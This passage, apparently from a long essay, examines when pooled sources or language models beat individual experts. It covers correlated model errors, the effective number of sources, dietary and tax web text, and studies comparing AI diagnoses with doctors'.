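Suppose the lawyer and the cryptographer each write 80% of the text on their own subject. On a law question, the lawyer's advantage in accuracy is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and her advantage in volume is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the product is 0.36. On a cryptography question, both differences are −0.6, so the product is again 0.36. Even at temperature 1, the model answers 80% × 90% + 20% × 30% = 78% of the questions in each subject correctly, while each expert averages 60% across the two. If both wrote equally about everything, the average product would be zero and the model would score 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text on the other's subject, the model would score 42%.

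The condition follows from comparing the model with each expert separately. The model's score on each question is a weighted average of the two experts' scores, so it beats a overall only if E[g(b|x) × (r(b,x) − r(a,x))] is positive, meaning that b's contributions raise the model's score more than they lower it. It beats b overall only if the same holds with a and b swapped. Adding the two inequalities gives the condition.

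But the condition doesn't guarantee transcendence. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of all medical questions correctly, a layperson answers 50% correctly, and the doctor writes 80% of the text. The average product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is above zero, yet at temperature 1 the model scores only 82%, which is worse than asking the doctor directly.

Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their invented facts into 5,000 areas and giving each expert different strengths. Each expert knew 10% of all the facts in one version and 1% in another. With enough experts, the model's answers were almost all correct, and its accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

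These simulated experts were unusually reluctant to discuss unfamiliar subjects. A number between 0 and 1 set the strength of this reluctance, and the tested values ranged from 0.8 to 1. Even at 0.8, an expert who knew nothing about an area would leave out 80% of the facts that might have come up. Real people are probably less reluctant, judging by the comments under news articles about vaccines.

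### Generalisation

Unlike denoising and selection, generalisation doesn't need anybody to have written the right answer. Suppose one pharmacologist writes that a drug blocks a certain enzyme, and another writes that the same enzyme clears a second drug from the body. Someone who combines the two facts can work out that taking both drugs may be dangerous, even if nobody has written about the combination.

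Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that needed two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had won. No single expert knew both the screenwriter and the award. During training, the model saw up to 80,000 two-step answers in which one expert knew both facts, so it could learn the form of the question. The researchers used a larger model for this harder task, with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

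The model learned the individual facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the new two-step questions correctly. Guessing the most common answer of the right type got 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised the model's score to 37%. The score rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate step, naming the screenwriter before giving the award. Abreu and colleagues note that writing down this step turns the task back into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

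There is also a theoretical reason to expect models to combine facts. A learner can memorise every two-step answer separately, or it can store the single facts and a rule for chaining them together. Once there are more two-step answers than single facts, the second option takes less storage, so a learner biased towards simple solutions should adopt it. The experiment had 80,000 two-step answers and 54,500 single facts, which should have been enough to favour the rule unless it was hard to learn. The score of 34% suggests that the argument describes real models only loosely.

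### Does real web text meet the conditions?

Tax law probably meets the selection condition fairly well. Few people write about depreciation schedules outside of work, so most of the text comes from tax authorities, courts, accountants and law firms, who can lose cases or clients if they get the rules wrong. These professionals write far more than the people who claim that nobody has to pay income tax. This argument rests on incentives, and a count of who writes about tax might contradict it.

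A model trained on competent writers can still give a wrong answer when the law changes. If a government raised a tax threshold in April, a few pages would give the new figure, but a decade of pages would give older figures that were correct at the time. The model's most probable answer might then be several years out of date. Small countries have a similar problem, because a question about Irish inheritance tax may match far more text about British inheritance tax.

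Diet looks much worse. Murakami, Shinozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Web-Based Content on Diet and Nutrition Written in Japanese*, searched Google for 107 popular phrases about diet and classified the publishers of 1,703 pages they found. Technology companies and mass media published 27.8% of the pages and food manufacturers another 14.5%. Medical institutions published 12.6%, and government and academic institutions 11.5%. Almost 58% of the pages carried advertising, and only 40% cited any source at all. (Medical institutions were no model here, since just 29% of their pages cited one.)

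These figures show who writes about diet, but Murakami and colleagues didn't check whether the pages were accurate. *Content accuracy and readability of dietary advice available on webpages* (Fappa and Micheli, 2024) reviewed 29 studies that had checked pages like these, mostly in English and mostly against official guidelines. Between 16% and 49.6% of websites contained advice that conflicted with the evidence or guidelines, and for weight loss the range was 54% to 94%. Commercial sites did worse than the rest.

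If the same pattern holds in both languages, the less accurate publishers write more about diet than the more accurate ones, whereas selection requires the opposite. But Fappa and Micheli report that an earlier review found very inconsistent results across studies on whether commercial, academic or government pages were more accurate. The review appears to be Denniss, Lindberg and McNaughton (2023), *Quality and accuracy of online nutrition-related information*, which also covered social media.

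Denoising might still give a model the right answer to most dietary questions, because the correct answer may be the most common one if fewer than half of the websites give bad advice. Weight loss is the exception, because most sites in those studies contained errors. But a site with one error among ten claims counts as inaccurate in such studies, so the proportion of wrong answers to any particular question could be much lower. Denoising is also more likely to work if the bad sites each recommend a different miracle food than if they all recommend the same one.

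Chatbots have shown roughly the pattern this would predict. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of five chatbots, in the versions available in February 2025, on 50 questions each. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. The researchers worded the questions to draw out bad advice, so the overall failure rate may be too high, but they did this in every subject. The chatbots may have done well on vaccines, despite the many false claims written about them, because health agencies and researchers write even more, or because the companies trained their models with special care on such a notorious subject. The test can't separate these two explanations.

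Training on bad writing about weight loss doesn't always lead to bad answers. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, evaluators reviewed answers to questions about weight-loss surgery and judged 5.4% of the chatbots' answers incorrect, compared with 17.3% of the experts'. None of the incorrect answers came from the two ChatGPT versions tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The training data for those models presumably included text promoting miracle diets, so the mixture of text on the web can't fully explain how a chatbot answers.

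### What post-training and retrieval add

Zhang and colleagues leave out post-training, and the models in both papers learned only by imitation. The models people use have had further training, which changes the argument in two ways.

Training on examples and ratings changes whose answers influence the model most. OpenAI hired experienced professionals to help create training data for GPT-6 Astra. If a company has dietitians write model answers about weight loss, or rate the model's own answers, a few thousand examples can outweigh millions of web pages. In terms of the selection condition, the company increases g for people with high r.

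When a small group of raters decides what counts as a good answer during training, nobody outvotes their mistakes. Raters can reward only what they recognise as good, and they may prefer an agreeable or confident answer to a correct one. This training makes a model less like a crowd and more like its raters, so its reliability depends partly on whom the company hired and how they were instructed.

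A model can improve further by training on problems whose solutions can be checked, because nobody needs to know the answers in advance. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful methods more likely. The model can therefore learn a method that no person has written down. Abreu and colleagues say that their three routes don't cover this kind of discovery.

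Chess again shows how much difference it makes to reward success. The imitators reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaZero, a chess program that learned from the results of games against itself, far surpassed the best conventional programs of its day. Those programs were already much stronger than any human. AlphaZero isn't a language model, but its training used the same basic idea.

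How much this kind of training can improve a model depends on the quality of the check. A program can verify that a proof is valid or that software runs. For a medical case, it can only compare the model's diagnosis with a doctor's diagnosis on file, so the model can learn the doctor's mistakes. Properly checking dietary advice might take thirty years. Kahneman and Klein found that human experts need prompt and clear feedback to develop reliable intuitions. The same requirement limits this kind of training, so it should help a model more with calculating a tax bill than with choosing a diet.

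Retrieval, which means looking something up before answering, can solve the problem of the outdated tax threshold. A model that opens the tax authority's current page can give the new figure even if every page in its training data gave an old one. Pooling then contributes very little to the figure, which is as reliable as the page if the model chose a suitable page and read it correctly.

For diet, choosing the right web page is the difficult part. Murakami and colleagues took their sample from the first three pages of Google's results because few people look further. A model that ran the same searches and repeated whatever came up would repeat claims from food manufacturers as well as from hospitals.

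## When do many sources count for no more than one?

If nine of the ten pages a model finds give the same answer, nine people may have worked it out separately, or one person may have worked it out and the other eight may have copied it. Condorcet's theorem assumes independent voters, so it applies only to the first case. Goldman discusses the second when he asks whether a novice should side with the larger group of experts.

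### The guru and the rumour

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, because they always give his answers. Yet someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers agree. Rumours can work the same way. If four people repeat a story that they all accepted uncritically from one source, hearing it from all four is no better evidence than hearing it from one.

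Goldman proves the point with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write H for a claim, X(H) for the event that the first source believes it, and Y(H) for the event that the second does. The strength of the first source's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable his belief is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

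P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)

The vertical bar means "given". For both sources together, the ratio is

[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H)]

so the second source contributes only the second bracket.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source who is right 80% of the time asserts it. He is four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second, equally reliable source independently agrees, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. A follower who repeats whatever the first source says would agree whether the claim was true or false, so his agreement leaves it at 80%. The same is true of a follower who adopts a random 40% of the first source's opinions, because he is still equally likely to agree either way. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating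 reflector.

A second believer therefore adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. He might be if he reaches his view without the first source, as a second eyewitness does, or if he listens to the first source's reasons, thinks of objections, and agrees only once he has answered them. If an editor lets through 90% of true claims and 45% of false ones, his approval doubles the odds that a claim is true, which would raise the 80% to 89%.

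### One claim on a thousand web pages

Suppose a blogger misreads a study and writes that a certain vitamin prevents migraines, and a thousand other sites copy the claim without checking it. By Goldman's argument, the thousand copies count for no more than the blogger's post alone. In pretraining, however, each page that repeats the claim pushes the model a little further towards repeating it, whether or not the page's author checked anything. Developers usually remove near-identical pages before training, but reworded copies are harder to catch. A model that looks things up may still cite five pages that all go back to the same blogger.

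Many sources can count as one even if none of them copied another. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. When they all say a chicken is male, the chance that they are right is 90%, the same as if only one of them had looked. In Barnett's account, the other opinions add nothing because we could have predicted in advance that they would all agree. A thousand health writers who each consult the same outdated guideline also count as one source, even if they have never read each other's work.

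In another of his examples, Dawn asks three friends for the answer to a logic problem and adopts the most popular answer. She may be more reliable than any of them, but someone who has already heard all three learns nothing from her. The example isn't about AI, but a model that gives the most common answer in its training data is in Dawn's position. A patient who reads several popular websites and then confirms their advice with a model may be counting the same pages twice.

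### Can a copier add evidence?

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that a dependent opinion adds nothing, and offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his objection with people who believe a particular weather forecaster. They may know nothing about meteorology and still be good judges of meteorologists, so if several sensible people trust her, that is some reason to trust her too. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Most climate scientists may depend on a few colleagues for a given result, but they are well placed to know whose results are sound.

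An example shows how much such a follower can add. Suppose half of all forecasters are right 90% of the time, and the other half guess and are right 50% of the time. If the chance of rain is 50% to begin with, a forecast of rain from an unknown forecaster raises it to 70%. Now suppose a follower who knows nothing about the weather trusts 90% of the good forecasters and 30% of the guessers. If he trusts the forecaster who predicted rain, the chance of rain rises to 80%.

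Coady is therefore right that a copier can add evidence, but the example meets Goldman's condition. The follower usually avoids the guessers, and a forecaster who turns out to be wrong is more likely to be one of them, so the follower is more likely to agree with a correct forecast than with an incorrect one. As Barnett's account also shows, the follower's agreement adds nothing once we know that he has approved of this forecaster, because we can then predict that he will repeat her forecast. Similarly, a site that copies a health agency because of the agency's record provides some evidence about the agency, but a site that copies whatever attracts visitors provides none.

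Coady makes a related argument for rumours. People tend to pass on only what they find plausible, so a story that has spread widely has passed many checks. Alexandra replies that what people find plausible depends on what they already believe. His example is the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews committed ritual murder, which spread in medieval Europe among people who already hated them. He accepts that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, because colleagues have a stake in the truth and somebody usually knows the facts.

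Counting the sources that repeat a claim also leaves out those that saw it and didn't repeat it. Suppose editors, each judging separately, repeat 60% of the true claims they see and 50% of the false ones. Each repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so ten of them multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 6. But if ten other editors saw the claim and left it out, the combined ratio falls to about 0.7, and the claim is less likely than it was before any editor considered it. A web search returns only the pages that made the claim, so a reader can't tell how many editors left it out.

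### The effective number of sources

Most groups of sources fall between the guru's followers and complete strangers, and error correlation (ρ) measures where. For two sources, ρ is 0 if one is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the other is, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same questions. If each gets 30% of questions wrong, both are wrong on 9% of questions when ρ is 0 and on 17% when ρ is 0.39.

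The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish developed the formula for surveys. If n estimates have errors of the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For nine models with an average correlation of 0.39, m is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

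| Number of sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so adding sources soon adds little unless the new ones make different mistakes. The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for votes. It also ignores quality, and two excellent sources may well be better than nine independent bad ones.

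### How often do models err together?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is unsurprising, since a plausible wrong answer can mislead people too. But models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

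Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models are wrong on the same questions. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

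The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation where the models erred independently, the vote was right about 94% of the time. Some questions are hard for everybody, which would make even unrelated models fail together, but Kohli estimated that this explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, so the estimate missed questions that are easy for people and hard for models.

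Choosing models from different companies helped very little. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Stronger models have since replaced most of the nine. If the trend that Kim and colleagues found has continued, the new models make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

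Voting did better in a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 84.3% and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored about 75%.

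Correlated errors don't explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model, because weak models also lowered the vote's accuracy. Some shared errors were also due to the questions. All 15 models missed five questions, but one of these asked about a document the models hadn't been given, and another depended on a point that legal scholars dispute.

### Where do shared errors come from?

Popular misconceptions are the most obvious source of shared errors, because every large collection of web text contains them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three models' forecasts with those of people on the forecasting site Metaculus. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people's tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance of an event varied by topic much as the models' did, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro infers that the models inherited these biases from human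 writing. But the comparison covered only five topics, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

Some people publish falsehoods deliberately. A company that sells a supplement can pay for hundreds of articles praising it. If few other people write about it, the paid articles may be most of what any developer's web crawl collects on the subject, and several companies' models may then recommend the supplement. In the previous section's terms, the least accurate people would have written most of the sources.

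Retracted research causes a similar problem without anyone intending it. In 1998 The Lancet published a paper that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and it retracted the paper in 2010. The retraction did not change the articles and books that had repeated the claim over those twelve years. Many people have written about that retraction, so models have plenty of chances to learn about it. But fifty papers might cite a retracted trial of an obscure drug, while only one notice reports the retraction.

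Similar training can also produce similar mistakes. In the Colombian test, all 15 models missed two questions whose correct option was "both" or "none", apparently because they favour a specific answer that sounds right. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) examined a stage of post-training that steers a model towards the replies people prefer, using questions about popular misconceptions to test copies of the same model. After this stage, the correlation between the copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Since they compared each model only with itself, the experiment shows that the training makes a model repeat its own mistakes more consistently, but not whether it makes rival companies' models more alike.

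None of these studies traced wrong answers back to particular training texts, so we don't know how much each cause contributes.

Running models separately does not remove mistakes they already share. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that independent experts are valuable because they examine a claim from more critical viewpoints. Ten identical experts who each decided alone would be more like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. Wright adds that influence between experts isn't always harmful, because two people who compare notes may rule out an error that neither could alone.

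### What is a second model worth?

Suppose two models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their error correlation is 0.39. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 77%, compared with 84% if their errors were independent. In Goldman's terms, the first model's answer contributes a likelihood ratio of 2.3, and the second model's agreement contributes only 1.4. The second answer is worth having because it takes only a few seconds, but it provides much less evidence than an independent opinion would.

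Asking the same model again is worth even less. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same small model, which makes ten copies worth 1.4 independent sources. Pooling answers from 40 copies was not noticeably more accurate than pooling answers from 5. The correlation across four small models from different developers was 0.40, and ten sources with that correlation would be worth 2.2 independent ones.

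Disagreement between models may be more useful than agreement. When all nine models in Kohli's panel gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, but when they split, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A user whose two models disagree knows that the question needs checking. Unanimity is less reassuring than it looks, because 9.1% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and independent models of that quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

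How the user asks probably matters too. If the user pastes the first model's answer into a second model and asks whether it is correct, the second may follow that answer instead of reaching its own. Asking the original question again, without the first answer, is safer. Even then, the second model tends to miss mistakes it shares with the first. Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers were used as the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

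If both models search the web, the user should also check whether they found the same page. If a doctor shares fewer of the first model's errors than the second model does, the doctor is the better second opinion.

### Don't human experts share their mistakes too?

Doctors read the same textbooks, learn from the same teachers and adopt the same fashionable treatments, so comparing models with perfectly independent humans would be unfair. Most of the clinicians in the survey by Morgan and colleagues overestimated the chance of disease, and taking the median of a thousand such clinicians' estimates would not remove that error. The insurance underwriters in Kahneman's study instead gave scattered quotes, so averaging them would have removed much of the error.

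Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. That is well below the models' 0.33 to 0.39 on the same three sets of questions. But the annotators weren't credentialed experts, and their majority answer was treated as correct. A mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct, so this method makes people look more independent than they are.

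Spiro reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites earlier research that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. These figures may not be comparable, because the earlier research may have calculated the correlation differently. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By this measure, two forecasters who always said about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, simply because they faced the same outcomes.

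Pooled diagnoses offer better evidence about people with professional training. In the study by Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, groups of nine beat the average individual by about 20 percentage points even when only one diagnosis counted. By voting, Kohli's nine models gained less than 5 points over their average member, and the 15 models in the Colombian test gained about 10. Doctors' mistakes probably overlap less than models' do, but the tasks exaggerate the difference. A doctor can name any of hundreds of wrong diseases, so wrong answers scatter, whereas a multiple-choice test offers only two or three wrong options. A fair comparison would need doctors and models to answer the same open questions.

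Even if experts are much more independent of one another than models are, that helps only people who consult several experts. A patient who sees one doctor has one source, and that doctor's colleagues can't correct a mistake they never hear about.

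## Do models diagnose and treat better than individual doctors?

On written cases, models working alone now tend to find the correct diagnosis more often than individual doctors given the same cases. Results for treatment are more mixed, and there is little evidence about the rare mistakes that do the most harm.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published the most thorough comparison, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in *Science* in April 2026. They ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, mostly an early version called o1-preview, and compared the results with the scores of several hundred doctors. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

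### Six experiments

The first experiment used 143 puzzling cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published as diagnostic exercises. Two doctors graded the model's lists of possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. On 101 of these cases, the model did better than doctors had in an earlier study. The model might have read some of the answers in training, so the researchers compared cases from before and after its training cutoff. Its accuracy was 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a gap that could be due to chance or a little memorisation.

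The second experiment used 20 virtual patients from a teaching programme. Graders scored each written assessment on a 10-point scale for how well it set out the reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 assessments, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians (fully trained hospital doctors) and 16 of 72 for doctors still in training. This tests explaining a diagnosis in writing, which a language model ought to be good at. The researchers also checked how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses (dangerous ones a doctor must rule out) were on each initial list of diagnoses. The model's median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the doctors'.

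The third experiment tested management, meaning what to do next for a patient. Twenty-five experts had helped to develop the five cases and the scoring scheme. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and 34% for doctors using their normal reference sources.

The fourth experiment used six unpublished diagnostic cases, so the model can't have memorised them. The model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for the doctors. But there were only six cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage ran from just below zero to 41 percentage points. Because that interval includes zero, Brodeur and colleagues overstate this result when they write in their abstract that the model outperformed doctors in every experiment.

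The fifth experiment reused the scenarios in which Morgan and colleagues had asked clinicians to estimate the chance of disease. The model's estimates were about as good as GPT-4's and varied much less than the clinicians'. It outperformed the clinicians most clearly when estimating the chance of heart disease after a test.

In the sixth, the researchers took the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital as they stood at three points during each patient's stay. The full version of o1 and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attendings graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and they rarely tried to guess. The table shows how often each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

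| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model had its largest lead at triage, when the least information was available. It was right or very close for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two doctors. By admission, its lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

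### What the experiments leave open

Both the model and the doctors had only text. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, says in an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that models are very good at putting together information a physician has collected, or at collecting it verbally from a patient. They are not good at the rest of the work, such as examining the patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or phoning someone who knows more. The two comparison doctors couldn't do these things in the experiment either, so it fairly compared them with the model at reading records but not at seeing patients.

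Two doctors are also a small sample of the profession. Both specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. At admission, the performance gap between them was more than three times the gap between the better doctor and the model.

Most of the other experiments used historical controls, meaning that the doctors' scores came from earlier studies. The researchers graded the model's answers later, so a slightly more generous grader could have widened the gap. The emergency experiment avoided this problem, but its two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51, or moderate. Because the graders didn't know which lists came from the model, their disagreements should have made the comparison less precise without favouring either side.

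Brodeur and colleagues add that the main job in an emergency department is often to decide who needs treatment at once, who needs a bed and who can go home, rather than to name the disease. A doctor who can't yet tell a kidney stone from appendicitis may still know that the patient shouldn't leave.

### Having to ask for the facts

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tested a Microsoft system on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which were turned into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or a model starts with a short description of the patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full record and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Each visit and test adds to the total cost.

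Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator has an ordinary language model play a panel of physicians who debate what to ask next. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, it often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis. Microsoft first claimed that the system was right in 85% of cases and four times as accurate as physicians (Fortune, 2025). In a later version of the study, published in Science in October 2026, the system scored 83% and generalist physicians who could consult reference materials scored 36%, so its lead had fallen from fourfold to a little over twofold (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026). International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system also chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

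The doctors in the 2025 version attempted only 56 of the cases, and the journal selects its cases for difficulty and teaching value. A generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist, so a score of 36% is weak evidence of how well she does her ordinary work. None of the patients has a minor illness such as a cold, so a doctor or model that suspected a rare disease in everyone would score well on this test but would do harm in a family practice.

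### Ten models and the doctors on the ward

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) compared models' diagnoses with those doctors had made while treating real patients. They gave ten models from four companies patient records, including text, scans and X-rays, from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For 300 of the patients, a pair of senior specialists reviewed the record and agreed on a reference diagnosis.

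Three of the ten models then scored every diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the specialists' answer. They were not told where each diagnosis came from. They showed no preference for their own answers and were about a point stricter than human graders. All three ranked the ward's diagnoses last. The best model, GPT-5.1, averaged 3.36, and the ward averaged 2.72. Even the weakest models beat the ward in at least 62% of cases.

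The comparison was somewhat unfair to the ward's doctors. They wrote their notes to get patients treated, under heavy time pressure, and didn't know anyone would score them. The models read the completed record, including results of tests the doctors had ordered because of what they already suspected. The researchers also picked 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the doctors disagreed about them. However, the doctors also came last on the other 139.

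Despite the good average, 10% to 18% of outputs, depending on the model, scored 2 or lower for safety. The jury's instructions defined those scores as probable major harm or worse if doctors acted on the answer. The figure for the ward was 20% to 23%. These percentages depend heavily on how strict the grader is. After the researchers adjusted the scores to match those of human specialists and set a different cut-off, the rate was below 3% for the ward and for every model.

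Some of the "unsafe" answers may also have been correct. The researchers gave the study's most senior doctors the 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the specialists, along with both sides' diagnoses. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists when judged against the senior doctors' verdicts, though the lead was statistically clear for only two. The researchers chose these cases because of the disagreement, so the result doesn't show that models generally do better than panels of specialists.

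### Real patients in a clinic

Doctors did about as well as an AI system in a study of ordinary appointments. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a system Google built to interview patients by text chat. At a primary care clinic in Boston, 98 patients talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors read each patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis.

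AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Other doctors rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans alongside those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or for the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but the doctors rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

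The clinicians' diagnoses weren't independent of AMIE's, because the clinic sent them AMIE's transcript before the appointment, although in about a quarter of the surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read it. The clinicians could also examine the patient. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reference standard was a doctor's opinion, often that of the same clinician. All three probably helped the clinicians, so a tie is a respectable result for AMIE, though the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint.

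### Why is treatment harder to compare?

A diagnosis usually concerns a fact about the patient, such as whether her appendix is inflamed, which a surgeon will eventually find out. The best treatment also depends on her other illnesses, what she can afford, which side effects she will put up with and what the local hospital offers. Two good doctors may recommend different treatments, and because the patient can only have one, nobody learns how the other would have turned out. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on second opinions which found that it isn't always possible to tell which of two opinions was more accurate. In some settings, a second opinion changed the treatment more often than the diagnosis.

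Treatment also varies by country and changes over time. The recommended antibiotic for pneumonia, for example, may differ between the US and the UK. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) draws thousands of test cases from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors with US and international editions. Google's strongest models scored about 90% or more on listing possible diagnoses but did worse on choosing tests and treatments. Where the two editions disagreed, the models scored 11 percentage points higher when the US edition supplied the correct answer than when the international edition did. They also often followed guidance that the publisher had since replaced.

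The scoring can favour models. In most of these studies, a list of five diagnoses counts as right if one of them is right, with no penalty for the other four. Graders who check a treatment plan against a list of recommended steps mainly take off points for omissions, even though in practice every extra test costs money and may turn up something harmless that leads to more tests. A model can list every test, referral and precaution in a few seconds, while a doctor usually writes down the two or three things she will do first.

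This probably explains part of the doctors' low match rate in the same study. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 of the cases, and only 50.5% fully matched the recommendations. Bergamaschi and colleagues warn against concluding that a model would do the doctors' job better. More than half the cases came from hospital or specialist medicine, where these doctors don't usually work, and most of the departures from the recommendations were omissions. On cases from clinics like their own, 61% of their plans matched.

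The same bias may have helped o1-preview in the management experiment, where it scored 89% and the doctors 34%. Both scores came from a points scheme, and nobody rated whether the plans were affordable or practical. Graders did rate this in the Boston clinic, and the doctors scored higher. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) had found a similar weakness with simulated patients. AMIE's plans were at least as good as those of primary care doctors and more precise, but some of its recommendations would have been hard to carry out.

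Models' overspending on tests can be corrected. Most models have never had to take cost into account. When Microsoft's researchers put a price on every test and built a system that considered those prices, it ordered cheaper tests than the doctors did.

### Sending too many people to the doctor

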